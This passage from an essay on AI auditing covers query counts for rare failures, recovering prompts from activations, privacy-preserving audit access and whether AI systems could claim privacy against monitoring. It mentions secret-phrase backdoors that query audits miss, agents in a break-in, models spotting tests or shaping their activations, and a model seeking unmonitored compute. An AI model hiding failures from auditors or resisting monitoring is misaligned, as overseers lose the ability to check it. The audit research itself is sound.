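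With the richer outputs, the tests also addressed a different hypothesis, because they compared the groups' average scores instead of their approval rates. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. Everyone in one group scores 0.6, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, but the lender approves all of the first and only half of the second. Auditors who compared only the averages would conclude more quickly, but wrongly, that the lender treated the groups alike.

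Goyal and colleagues have since measured how far more queries or computing power can make up for less access.

### What 30,000 queries can show

For rare failures, the number of queries matters most. The approximation given earlier has an exact form. If each independent query produces a failure with probability p, the number that auditors need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

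The audit can be treated as a test of the null hypothesis that the system never fails in this way, which a single failure is enough to reject. The test needs 29,956 queries, or about 30,000, for 95% power against a failure rate of one in 10,000. Against a rate of one in 100,000, the same 30,000 queries give only 26% power, so a clean result does not show that the system never fails. If the developer capped the audit at 10,000 queries to protect its trade secrets, the power against the one-in-10,000 failure would fall to 63%.

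Internal access can sometimes help with failures too rare to sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that records final-layer activations for a sample of inputs and splits each into a part that favours the rare output and a remainder. It then combines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 recordings give a million combinations. Auditors can use these to estimate the probability of an output they have never seen. The estimate may be biased, because the method assumes the two parts vary independently and they may not. Another method, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects the estimate for the search, worked better in the 2024 paper's experiments.

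As the example of the car in snow showed, such calculations depend on which inputs the auditors draw. Suppose the hiring tool misreads certificates from foreign universities and wrongly rejects one in 100 applicants who hold them, but makes no such mistake with anyone else. The number of queries the auditors need then depends on what share of the test applications include a foreign certificate.

| Test applications with a foreign certificate | Chance of a failure per query | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing one |
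|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| One in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| One in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| None | 0 | No number is enough |

An employer that has only recruited locally may have no such applications in its records, and Local Law 144 directs auditors to those records. Auditors could run the tool on 30 million applications from them without seeing the failure. If the employer then begins to recruit abroad, the tool will wrongly reject one in 100 of the new applicants. The method that recombines activations would not reliably solve this problem, because it also starts from a sample of inputs.

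Auditors who understood how a system worked could in principle do better. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating that code's probability is easy because the outputs can be treated as random. The example is theoretical, and auditors rarely understand a language model well enough to reason about it this way.

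Permission to query is therefore a weak minimum on its own. Cen and Alur's definition already lets auditors choose their own inputs, which an audit limited to historical records does not. Auditors also need enough queries to detect the failure rates that matter, and information about who will use the system and for what. If the employer told them that it planned to recruit abroad, they could test foreign certificates directly with 299 queries. Such information would often be easy to provide. Auditors should also report which kinds of applicant they tested, since a clean result for local applicants is little evidence about others.

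### Finding the right hypothesis

Cen and Alur assume that someone has already chosen the hypothesis an audit will test. Critics can object that auditors may need to look inside a system to learn which hypothesis is worth testing. Nobody would think to check foreign certificates, for example, without some reason to suspect them. If auditors must state a hypothesis before they get access, they may never get the access they need to form one.

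The best reply is that auditors can ask for access in stages. In their earlier draft, Cen and Alur suggest using statistical audits to find problems, which auditors could then investigate more thoroughly, for example by requiring the developer to disclose more. An unexplained difference in selection rates would be enough reason to ask for records or activations.

Auditors can use each result to choose their next query instead of following a fixed list. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a procedure that lets them do this and stop at any point without raising the false-alarm rate above its limit. It tests two opposing null hypotheses together, one that the system has no failure mode in which its performance falls below a chosen threshold, and the other that the auditors have a search strategy that will find one. In the paper's experiments, auditors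 could sometimes reach a statistically rigorous conclusion after only 20 observations. But passing such an audit certifies the system as robust only if the auditors' search is powerful enough.

Auditors can find a failure by querying a model when the failure leaves some trace in the outputs. If a model misbehaves only when it receives a secret phrase, its other answers may give no hint of this, and auditors who must first name a specific suspicion may never qualify for deeper access. A rule that addressed the objection would also accept a more general reason, such as that a hidden failure could do serious harm and that queries could not plausibly rule it out. An audit's purpose could still determine how much access it gets, but auditors would have more freedom to explore than the hypothesis-testing framework suggests.

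Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If auditors run 20 independent tests on a fully compliant system, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Cen and Alur warn that testing for many things, or reusing the same data across audits, undermines the usual statistical guarantees. Auditors who find a suspicious pattern in a model's activations should therefore test it on new data. If they suspected from the hiring tool's activations that it had a problem with foreign certificates, testing it on 299 new applications would give them a 95% chance of seeing the problem in its outputs.

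## What deep access costs people and companies, and which safeguards help

Even an auditor with a good reason to look inside a model can cause harm. The audit could expose users' private conversations and the details of people who appear in the training data. The company could lose trade secrets, the model's weights, or know-how useful to rivals. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks, since other industries already show inspectors sensitive material. The extent of the risks depends on how deep the access goes and whose data the auditor runs through the model.

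### Users: activations can be turned back into text

A company that shares a model's activations can reveal what a user wrote, even though the activations look like meaningless numbers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for the standard design of language model, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, even at the last token alone, so the activations identify the prompt.

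"Almost surely" here means with probability one when training starts from random weights. For any two different prompts, the distance between their activations is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights so thin that random weights have no chance of landing on it. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Training does not then move the weights onto the thin set. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and never found two with the same activations. The proof does not cover models whose weights are rounded to save memory, but tests with rounded weights found no matches either.

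They then built a method for recovering the prompt from left to right, which works because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. Someone with the weights and the activations for the question about Dallas would try tokens in the first position until one, "What", reproduced the recorded activations. They would keep that token and repeat the search at each later position. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 1.28 million trials, compared with 10⁵¹ possible inputs. Using gradients to choose which tokens to try first, the search needed only about 270 candidates per token on average on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B.

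Later work has tested other models and longer prompts. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower search on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The search recovered content words almost perfectly, and most of its mistakes were on common function words. They also found that an attacker can check a reconstruction without seeing the original text, by running the reconstruction through the model and comparing its activations with those of the original.

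*What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies split inference, in which a phone runs a model's first few layers and sends the activations to a server that runs the rest. Companies have promoted this as a way to keep the user's text private. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) considers a safety auditor who is allowed to read activations and secretly keeps them.

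| Study | Model and activations | Weights needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, one layer, 20-token prompts | Yes | All 100 prompts recovered exactly |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Compressed Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, 10-token prompts | Yes | All prompts recovered exactly |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 Small, last layer, 10-token prompts | Yes | 66.9% recovered exactly, or 97.5% with a wider search |
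| Fan and colleagues | Ten models with 0.6 to 30 billion weights, after the fifth layer | Yes | 92% to 99.9% of tokens recovered on average |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, middle layer, one medical prompt of 4,112 tokens | Yes | Token match of 87 out of 100 |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, middle layer, long mental-health prompts | No | Token match of 91 out of 100 |

The token match in the last two rows is an F1 score, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens that the attacker recovered. The last row matters most for grey-box audits because the attacker doesn't need the weights. They can send a model their own prompts, record the activations, and train a second model to translate activations back into text. This method is less reliable than the others. The second model was trained on general conversations, and its score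 fell to about 60 on programming prompts.

All these attacks used the activations at every position in the prompt. Many probes need only one position, usually the last. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the last position is enough for an attack in principle, but left finding an efficient method to future work. An auditor who receives only that position's activations therefore poses less practical risk for now, though a company would be unwise to rely on this for records it means to keep.

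Adding random noise to the activations does not do much to stop an attacker from reconstructing text from them. In tests by Fan and colleagues on a small model, moderate noise still left about 95% of the reconstructed tokens correct. Noise strong enough to defeat the attack also ruined the model's answers. Fan and colleagues had more success with noise aimed in the directions that most disrupt reconstruction. Dong and colleagues tried four defences and could not stop their own attack without badly damaging the model's output.

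Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores or transmits activations is handling the user's text and should have the same legal duties as anyone else who handles it. This is the right rule. An auditor who already has permission to read a conversation learns nothing more about what the user wrote from the activations. The danger is that a company will treat activations as anonymous and share them more freely than the text, or delete a conversation but keep its activations.

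### Users: traits they never stated

Activations can also reveal things a user did not say outright. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes were trained on activations from thousands of synthetic conversations.

Whether this is a further loss of privacy depends on how much the text gives away by itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the full input:

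share of the available gain = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

A probe that scores 0.6 against a ceiling of 0.9 has captured 63% of the available gain if the floor is 0.1, but only 25% if the floor is 0.5. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies, including one about users' demographics, against a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held, but the text largely explained others. Where the text explains a probe's score, someone who can read the conversation can infer about as much as someone who can probe the model.

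The text of a real conversation may reveal little about these traits. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested whether a language model, Kimi, could guess people's traits from their conversations. Except for gender and English proficiency, Kimi did no better than always guessing the largest group. Probes on the activations of two other models beat that baseline at some later layers, though one model's probes failed to do so for education in one dataset. The probes had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, while Kimi had only instructions.

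These results don't establish how much harm trait inference adds when an auditor can already read the conversation. Trait inference is more serious at scale. Because a probe takes little compute to run, a company or government with a record of everyone's activations could sort millions of users by inferred age or status without reading their conversations.

### People in the training data

Language models memorise some of their training text, and Goyal and colleagues note that people can extract some of it through an ordinary query service. This risk therefore exists even in a black-box audit, but deeper access makes extraction easier. For example, someone who can see output probabilities can test whether a model has memorised a person's telephone number by checking whether it gives each correct digit a probability well above one in ten. Someone who has the weights can run as many of these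 checks as they like without the developer knowing.

The law may treat weights and activations differently. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a 2024 opinion in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data because training turns the data into abstract mathematical representations. If that is right, an auditor can hold a copy of the weights without holding personal data. But the opinion does not cover activations, and those from a user's conversation probably are personal data.

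Access to the training data exposes people most directly, because their information doesn't have to be extracted from the model. Auditors can often avoid this by asking questions about the data instead of browsing it. For example, to check whether a model was trained on a test, they could ask the company to search the data for the test questions and report the number of matches. The company could also use differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to each answer so that no one person's data changes it much.

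In its *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), OpenMined claims that outsiders can now answer almost any statistical question about an AI system without seeing the system or its data. OpenMined develops this kind of technology, so it has an interest in the claim. It concedes that differential privacy has difficulty hiding individuals when a platform has very few users. Restricting auditors to approved questions also limits the audit, because they will not come across problems that nobody thought to ask about.

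### Trade secrets

A model's outputs can reveal details of its design. Charnock and colleagues cite Carlini and co-authors (2024), who showed that the scores a model gives possible next tokens can reveal its hidden width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each position in the text.

A model with a width of 8,192 may produce 128,000 logits, but it calculates all of them from the same 8,192 numbers, so they cannot vary freely. If someone collects the full set of logits for many different prompts, at most 8,192 of those sets will be independent, and every other set will be a combination of them. Counting the independent sets gives the width. The width is a clue to the model's size and to what it costs to run, but it does not reveal the weights.

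An auditor who receives a model's raw activations can see its width without calculating it, because the width is the number of values in each activation vector. An auditor who sees every layer can also count the layers. To protect these facts, a company has to keep the activations on its own computers and give the auditor only the results of an analysis, such as a probe's accuracy.

Weaknesses in a model's safety filters are more important to keep secret. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learn where the filters are weak and how to get around them. Criminals could use this information if it leaked. Auditors can't look for these weaknesses without learning such details, so the company has to control who receives the findings and how they store them.

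### Theft, tampering and misuse

An auditor can read a model's activations without having a copy of its weights, so the risk of theft depends mostly on where the weights are kept. If the company sends the weights to an outside organisation, it has to trust that organisation's security as well as its own. If the weights stay on the company's servers, an auditor who wanted to steal them would have to secretly copy them off those servers.

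One defence against theft of a model's weights is to limit how much data can leave the server. This works poorly when auditors take raw activations away, because the activations for a text as long as a short novel can take up as much space as the weights. A security team could not tell from the volume alone whether an outgoing file was an audit record or a stolen model. A company that releases only probe scores can set the limit far below the size of the weights, because a million scores at two bytes each take up only two megabytes.

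Tampering requires permission to change the model, such as by fine-tuning it. The company can give auditors a separate copy to work on and delete it afterwards, so their changes never reach the public. This takes computing power but does not restrict the audit.

Misuse is harder to prevent and does not require access to internals. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Vetting evaluators and recording their queries should reduce this risk, though the developer can also see from the records what the evaluators are testing.

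### Knowledge carried between rivals

Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, so the same people may work for several competing developers. Charnock and colleagues point out that these evaluators could pass on tacit knowledge without meaning to. An evaluator who has seen one company solve a training problem may find it hard not to mention the solution to another company with the same problem.

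This risk depends more on documents, conversations and time with staff than on access to activations. An evaluator may learn little about how the company works from running a probe through an interface, but could learn a great deal from interviewing its engineers for a month.

Companies can use non-disclosure agreements, limit each evaluator to the information needed for their task, and divide the work so that nobody sees everything. Agreements deter people from repeating what they know, but people still remember it, so a company could also ask evaluators not to work for a rival for some months afterwards. That would burden a small field and deprive evaluators of some of the experience that makes them useful.

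### Costs that grow with depth, and costs that grow with coverage

Trade secrets and weights become more exposed as access gets deeper. Users become more exposed as an audit covers more of their conversations.

| Arrangement | Users exposed | What recipients could learn about the model |
|---|---|---|
| White-box audit on synthetic prompts | None | Its design, its weaknesses and, if security is poor, its weights |
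| Auditors read 1,000 real conversations as text | The users in those conversations | How it behaves |
| A probe scores every conversation and keeps only the scores | All, but only through the score | How often the probe finds what it looks for |
| Permanent logging of all activations | All | Its design, and how it processes every input |

Privacy is a strong objection to universal visibility but not to white-box access in general, since an audit on synthetic prompts exposes no user, however deep it goes. Permanently logging a model's internal representations would create a second record of everything users wrote, which a thief who also obtained the weights could turn back into text. The company would have to protect that record, even though most of the conversations in it would never be relevant to an audit.

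Confidentiality is a stronger objection to deep access. A company that would let auditors read thousands of conversations, with its users' consent, might reasonably refuse to let them take away the model's activations from ten prompts the auditors wrote themselves.

### Structured access through an interface

To test whether a chatbot represents its users' politics, auditors could send the company a set of prompts and ask it to train a probe on the layer 40 activations. The company's software would check that the request was on a list of permitted operations, run the model on the company's servers, and return the probe's accuracy. It would also record who made the request and when.

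This keeps the weights in place, and if auditors receive only results, it also protects most design details. The company can still see the auditors' tests and choose which model they run on. It also has to build and maintain the software, and Charnock and colleagues warn that it may not have staff with the time or experience to do this.

Outside evaluators already query frontier models through interfaces, sometimes with access to the chain of thought. According to Charnock and colleagues, they often get no deeper access than this. Charnock and colleagues class white-box access as a "more innovative" practice, beyond both current best practice and the state of the art, and see interfaces as one way to provide it.

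### Running the auditor's code in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer's processor and memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. It can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running. In an audit, the developer would encrypt the weights and the auditors would encrypt their tests. Both would inspect the program that would run the tests on the weights, check the signed statement to confirm that the enclave was running it, and then release their keys. The enclave would run the tests and output only the agreed result.

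This addresses the mutual privacy problem, because the developer doesn't see the questions and the auditors don't see the weights. OpenMined compares such methods to sniffer dogs, which can find drugs in a bag without anyone searching its other contents. The comparison holds only if the program is well designed. An enclave hides everything except the agreed output, so if that output includes raw activations, the auditors will receive all the information in them. The enclave also cannot show that the developer supplied the weights of the public model, unless both sides have a trusted fingerprint of that model to compare them with.

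Enclaves can be slow. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a system that runs only the privacy-critical operations in the enclave and the rest on ordinary graphics processors. That system gets through 3.7 times as much work as one that runs everything in the enclave.

A small enclave would not protect the auditors' secret questions if it ran only the model's first layers and passed the activations to the developer's ordinary processors. The developer has the weights, so it could reconstruct the questions from those activations. Dong and colleagues exactly recovered 53% of short prompts from the second layer of a Llama-2 model, and they note that small enclaves may have room for only one or two layers.

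OpenMined reports that LinkedIn, Dailymotion and X have worked with it to let outside researchers study their recommendation systems using privacy-protecting technology. In 2023, OpenMined said this technology was not yet widely deployed. Studying a recommendation system is also a different test of the technology from studying a frontier language model. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such tools probably had to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before anyone could use them reliably at scale. They mention, for example, the inconvenience that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

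### Working on the company's premises

When auditors work on site, the company screens them, gives them a computer with no outside connection, and sets up accounts that expire when the audit ends. Auditors read sensitive documents in a designated room, perhaps with an escort, and the computer records which files they open. Charnock and colleagues say other industries routinely use such measures.

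These controls make it hard to copy weights or documents while still letting auditors examine material in full and ask staff about it. They do not stop auditors from remembering what they saw, or keep the tests secret from the company, which can observe the whole audit. Someone also has to accompany the auditors and answer their questions, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a dedicated liaison.

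Outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, which protected its secrets but raised a dispute about who controls an auditor's findings.

### Synthetic and consented prompts

Auditors can write test prompts themselves or generate them with another model, then record every activation at every layer without revealing anything about a user. The prompts should not include real people's details, and the model may still reproduce private information from its training data. Testing with such prompts is common practice on frontier models, because evaluators who test a model before its release have no prompts from the public to use.

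Synthetic prompts may not resemble real use, so auditors may miss some failures, and a model may recognise the prompts as a test.

Consented prompts are real conversations that volunteers allow auditors to use. They give more realistic evidence, but volunteers may differ from other users, and a conversation may contain details about someone who never agreed to share them. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, makes the more basic objection that users cannot give informed consent if neither they nor the analysts know what a system does with data.

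This objection is weaker for a short audit than for a permanent archive. A volunteer can understand that auditors will read a conversation, and the activations contain no facts about the volunteer beyond those in the conversation. But nobody can foresee what future tools will be able to infer from stored data. A fixed purpose and a deletion date would remove much of that uncertainty.

### Proofs that let auditors check a claim

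A developer could also do most of the testing itself and prove to the auditors that it reported the results honestly. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) works out how much checking this requires. Auditors in this scheme query the model but do not need its weights.

Suppose a developer claims that 5% of a model's answers are harmful. The auditors want to accept the claim if the true rate is within one percentage point of 5%, and reject it if the rate is more than three points away. Either verdict is acceptable in between. The gap between these two limits, g, is two percentage points here, or 0.02.

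Auditors working alone would need on the order of 1/g² scored answers, because halving the error in an average takes four times as many answers. By a standard bound, they would need about 18,000 answers to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 5%.

With the developer's help, they could use a simple spot check:

1. The two sides agree on a large random sample of inputs.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them, scores every answer as harmful or not, and sends the auditors the full list of scores.
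3. The auditors check that the average is close to 5%.
4. They pick some of the answers at random, which the developer could not have predicted, and score those themselves.

The fourth step takes 368 evaluations instead of 18,000 because a false average requires many false scores. With about 88,000 inputs, sampling error is unlikely to exceed half a point, so a developer whose claim was off by more than three points would have to falsify at least 1% of the scores to pass. If the auditors recheck 368 answers, the chance that they miss every false score is (1 − 0.01)³⁶⁸, or about 2.5%.

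The auditors need on the order of 1/g rechecks because, to lie about the average, the developer has to falsify a share of the scores proportional to g. If the auditors halved the gap to one percentage point, they would need four times as many evaluations alone, but only about twice as many with the developer's help. Couteau and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do better than order 1/g. They also give a more elaborate version in which the developer does not have to send every score.

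The total work does not fall. The developer still has to score on the order of 1/g² answers, and in this example it scores more than the auditors would have scored alone. Having the developer do the scoring makes sense if it has more money and computing power, or if several auditors want to check the same claim.

The method also does not reduce the number of real inputs that auditors must collect, which Couteau and colleagues show has to stay on the order of 1/g². A proof about real use could therefore require auditors to handle tens of thousands of users' prompts, even though they would score only a few hundred answers. Auditors can avoid this by using synthetic inputs. Both sides run the same generator, starting from a number that neither could have chosen to its advantage, such as a lottery result, and the auditors generate only the inputs they want to check. However, the proof then applies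 only to synthetic inputs, not to real use.

The two sides also have to agree on which answers are harmful. If they disagree about a share κ of the answers, the usable gap shrinks to g − 2κ. In the example, disagreement over one answer in 200 would halve the gap, and disagreement over one in 100 would close it. People who judge the safety of chatbot answers may well disagree more often than one time in 100, so the method works better for questions with clear answers, such as accuracy or approval rates, than for disputed ones.

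These proofs protect the weights and leave the model's design out of the audit, but they establish only statistics about the model's behaviour, not the reasons for it. The auditors also need assurance that the developer did not change the model during the test or release a different one afterwards. Couteau and colleagues' results are mathematical, so they establish the resources that checking requires in principle, but they are not evidence of how well the method would work on a frontier model.

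Zero-knowledge proofs, which Charnock and colleagues and OpenMined both mention, use cryptography to prove that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. A developer could in principle prove that a particular set of secret weights produced a given answer or probe score, without auditors having to rerun anything. This would offer stronger protection than a spot check, but Charnock and colleagues say that tools including this one probably have to become more efficient before they are reliable at scale.

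## Whether an AI system could have a claim to privacy

The safeguards described so far protect people and companies. Synthetic prompts, for example, keep users' conversations out of an audit, but auditors still read the model's internal states. If the model mattered for its own sake, it might have a claim to keep those states private. This is the least developed argument for limiting access, and it concerns future systems more than present ones.

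### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a very thorough kind of inspection called thought logging, in which a second system would list an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change over time. His sample log, for a game of chess, contains the goal of winning, a judgement held with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

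Such a log would record more than which concepts are active inside a model. If a probe shows that "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete statement is ambiguous, because a system that believes lenders often refuse loans to some group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

To produce the log, the second system would need the model's weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and perhaps some facts about its surroundings. The log might never be complete, since a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests recording only the currently active attitudes, which the activations would contain, or only the most significant ones. A thought logger that ran continuously would amount to universal visibility, and would also interpret the model's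 internal states.

Chalmers thought existing methods were a long way from logging an AI system's thoughts and expected the work to take decades. Ordinary probes can't detect a belief that nobody anticipated. One newer method combines a probe for names with a probe for countries to identify facts such as "Greg lives in Italy", but it still finds only the kinds of fact it was designed to find. A chain of thought is already in sentences, but it is too unreliable and incomplete to serve as a log.

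Chalmers briefly and tentatively discusses whether thought logging is ethical. Logging a person's thoughts without consent would violate their privacy, and logging an AI system's thoughts could expose the person using it. He reports that few people think current AI systems have privacy rights, because the standard view is that they are not conscious and have no moral status. A future system might be conscious and a fully reflective, rational agent, in which case it would arguably have a moral status like ours, with similar rights, and thought logging might violate its privacy. People would have to weigh that violation against benefits such as preventing harm to humans. Chalmers says the right balance will be hard to find and doesn't propose a way to find it.

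A log of an AI system's goals and beliefs would not show that the system had a claim to privacy. Chalmers defines the states recorded in such a log broadly enough that even a thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

### Monitoring as surveillance

According to MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work on the subject, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims show in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025) that standard AI safety methods, including confinement, deception, surveillance and shutdown, would each raise ethical concerns if used on a being with moral status. They call the resulting tension between safety and welfare "moderately strong".

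They distinguish external surveillance, which watches what a system does, from internal surveillance, which examines the states that produce its behaviour. A filter that scans every conversation is therefore surveillance too, even though it never examines the model's activations. An auditor who gave up internal access out of concern for the model, but read all of its messages instead, would be replacing internal surveillance with external surveillance.

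Long, Sebo and Sims also distinguish two ways surveillance can take away freedom. The loss can be intrinsic (bad in itself) or extrinsic (bad because of its effects). Someone who discovers that a hidden camera filmed them at home for a year may feel wronged even if nobody watched the film, which illustrates an intrinsic loss. The loss is extrinsic when people who know about the camera stop doing things they would otherwise do. An AI system could suffer an intrinsic loss without learning that anyone had read its activations. An extrinsic loss would require some consequence, such as a developer finding an unwelcome goal in a thought log and retraining the system to remove that goal.

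The strength of an AI system's claim to privacy depends on which beings it resembles. Long, Sebo and Sims compare AI systems with infants, animals and criminal suspects. Parents watch infants almost constantly, and the infants are better off for it. People put tracking collars on wild animals, and critics are more likely to object to the collar's weight than to the loss of privacy. An adult suspect has a strong claim to privacy, but police can override it if they have good evidence against them.

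The comparison with suspects explains why monitoring an AI system on credible suspicion is easier to defend than monitoring all systems. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators had a specific reason to examine the agents involved. Reading every state of every system because one system might misbehave is more like tapping every telephone in a city. The analogy is imperfect because police can usually assume that most people are harmless, while developers may not know enough about a new kind of system to assume the same.

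In an August 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, said that safety monitoring could be violating rights to privacy "if present", but he thought it unlikely that it was currently causing any welfare harm. He also said that developers should refuse if a model claimed to be sentient and asked for unmonitored computing power with internet access.

### The argument in four premises

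The case against reading a system's activations for its own sake can be set out as follows:

1. The system has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake.
2. It has an interest in keeping its internal states private.
3. Reading its activations infringes that interest.
4. The safety benefits of reading them do not outweigh the infringement.

All four have to be true before an auditor would do wrong by looking. Each is open to serious objections.

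### Moral status

Many people would reject the claim that AI systems have moral status, because they think that only a conscious being can have welfare and that current systems are not conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) dispute this in *AI Wellbeing*, arguing that leading theories of belief, desire and pleasure, combined with leading theories of wellbeing, imply that some existing systems have wellbeing. They don't claim to have proved it. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that their arguments fail to show that an AI agent could have welfare without consciousness.

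A claim to privacy might also rest on something other than sentience. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers a hypothetical system called Antony, who might have moral status because of his agency or his desires even if he felt nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life as a person. They argue that neither capacity requires feeling, so an AI system could in principle be a person without being sentient. They do not believe that current systems have these capacities, or that future ones will unless developers set out to build them in.

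A claim to privacy depends more on personhood than on the capacity to suffer. Chalmers links a possible right to privacy with reflective, rational agency as well as consciousness. A system that could suffer but had no view of itself or its life might have a strong claim not to be hurt but little claim to privacy.

The premise is also hard to use in practice as an argument against inspection. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that established criteria for moral status require access to a being's inner states. People infer those states in animals from shared evolution and similar nervous systems, but they can't do the same with software. The paper concludes that ethics should not wait for verified inner states. But anyone who does want evidence of moral status will probably have to look for at least part of it inside the model, which a strict rule of privacy would prevent.

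### An interest in privacy

A being can have moral status without having much interest in privacy, as infants show. Considering why adults have this interest can help us judge whether an AI system might have it too. *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* mentions several harms that could come from devices that read people's brains: the mind is no longer a private space, others may take a thought out of context, and people who know that their thoughts are readable may come to have a diminished sense of themselves.

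Most of these harms depend on the person knowing about the device, or on somebody using what it reveals. A chatbot that handles one conversation, keeps no memory and never learns of the probe would not suffer them. An agent that worked for months, remembered its past and made its own plans would be a better candidate for a claim to privacy. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly doubt that something that exists for only a few minutes could be a person, although they allow that it could be sentient.

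There is some evidence that a model could change its internal states in response to being read. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The internal pattern for the word was above its usual level in both cases, but it was stronger when the models were told to think about the word. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. A chilling effect is therefore at least mechanically possible, but the experiment doesn't show that a model would mind being read.

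Developers might avoid the problem by training systems not to mind being read. Fish thinks a preference that developers deliberately train into a system can be real if the training instills it deeply. He doubts that merely telling Claude it likes pineapple would give it that preference. By the same reasoning, a deeply trained indifference to being read could be genuine. MINT's review describes an objection from *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2025), which argues that making a being whose desires derive entirely from what humans want would wrong it even if it served gladly. If that is right, the wrong would lie in how the developer made the system, and refusing to read its activations would not correct it.

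Howells-Whitaker and Lazar warn against simply giving artificial persons the same rights as human ones. They expect artificial persons to have different claims, because such persons would differ from humans in their personal identity and in what they need to continue existing. An artificial person might care more about being deleted or altered than about having its internals inspected.

### Whether reading activations infringes it

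People infer each other's thoughts from faces, tone and behaviour all the time, and hardly anyone objects. *Neuroscience, Mind Reading, and Mental Privacy* argues that it is difficult to say what would violate a right to mental privacy without also condemning this everyday mind reading. For example, a chess player's opponent may infer her plan from her moves, so anyone defending such a right must explain why a scientist may not infer the same plan from a brain scan.

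A plausible answer is that the player has some control over what her moves and face reveal, but almost none over what the scan reveals. This answer fits a language model less well, because Lindsey's results suggest that models have a little control over their activations, and a developer has usually shaped how they express themselves in text. The line between what a model discloses and what it keeps private may be less clear than it is for a person, particularly when the developer reads a chain of thought that users can't see.

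Another objection is that activations alone may not reveal what a system believes. On the theories of mental content that Chalmers calls the most popular, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. If the clear liquid in another planet's oceans were a different chemical, a person there whose brain matched yours would have a different belief when they thought "there is water in the ocean". Similarly, an auditor who had only a model's activations could not tell such beliefs apart. In practice, this does little to protect a model's privacy, because auditors usually know a great deal about its surroundings. Chalmers also argues that part of a thought's content, such as "the clear liquid around here", depends only on what is inside the thinker, and an auditor could in principle read that part from the activations.

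Some kinds of inspection can also infringe privacy more than others. A probe that checks only whether a chatbot represents the correct answer reveals far less than a log of everything it believes and wants. Storing activations without analysing them reveals nothing at the time, but someone could learn a lot from them later.

### Whether safety outweighs it

Even people who take AI welfare seriously may think that safety comes first. Chalmers expects people to weigh a system's privacy against harm to humans, and Fish warns against ruling out important safety measures at present. Prioritizing safety might be better for AI systems too. According to a comment in the forum discussion *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact?*, the researcher Carl Shulman thinks an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. *Understand, align, cooperate* argues that we often don't have to choose between protecting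 humans and protecting AI systems, because many of the best measures would do both, though it accepts that some conflicts remain.

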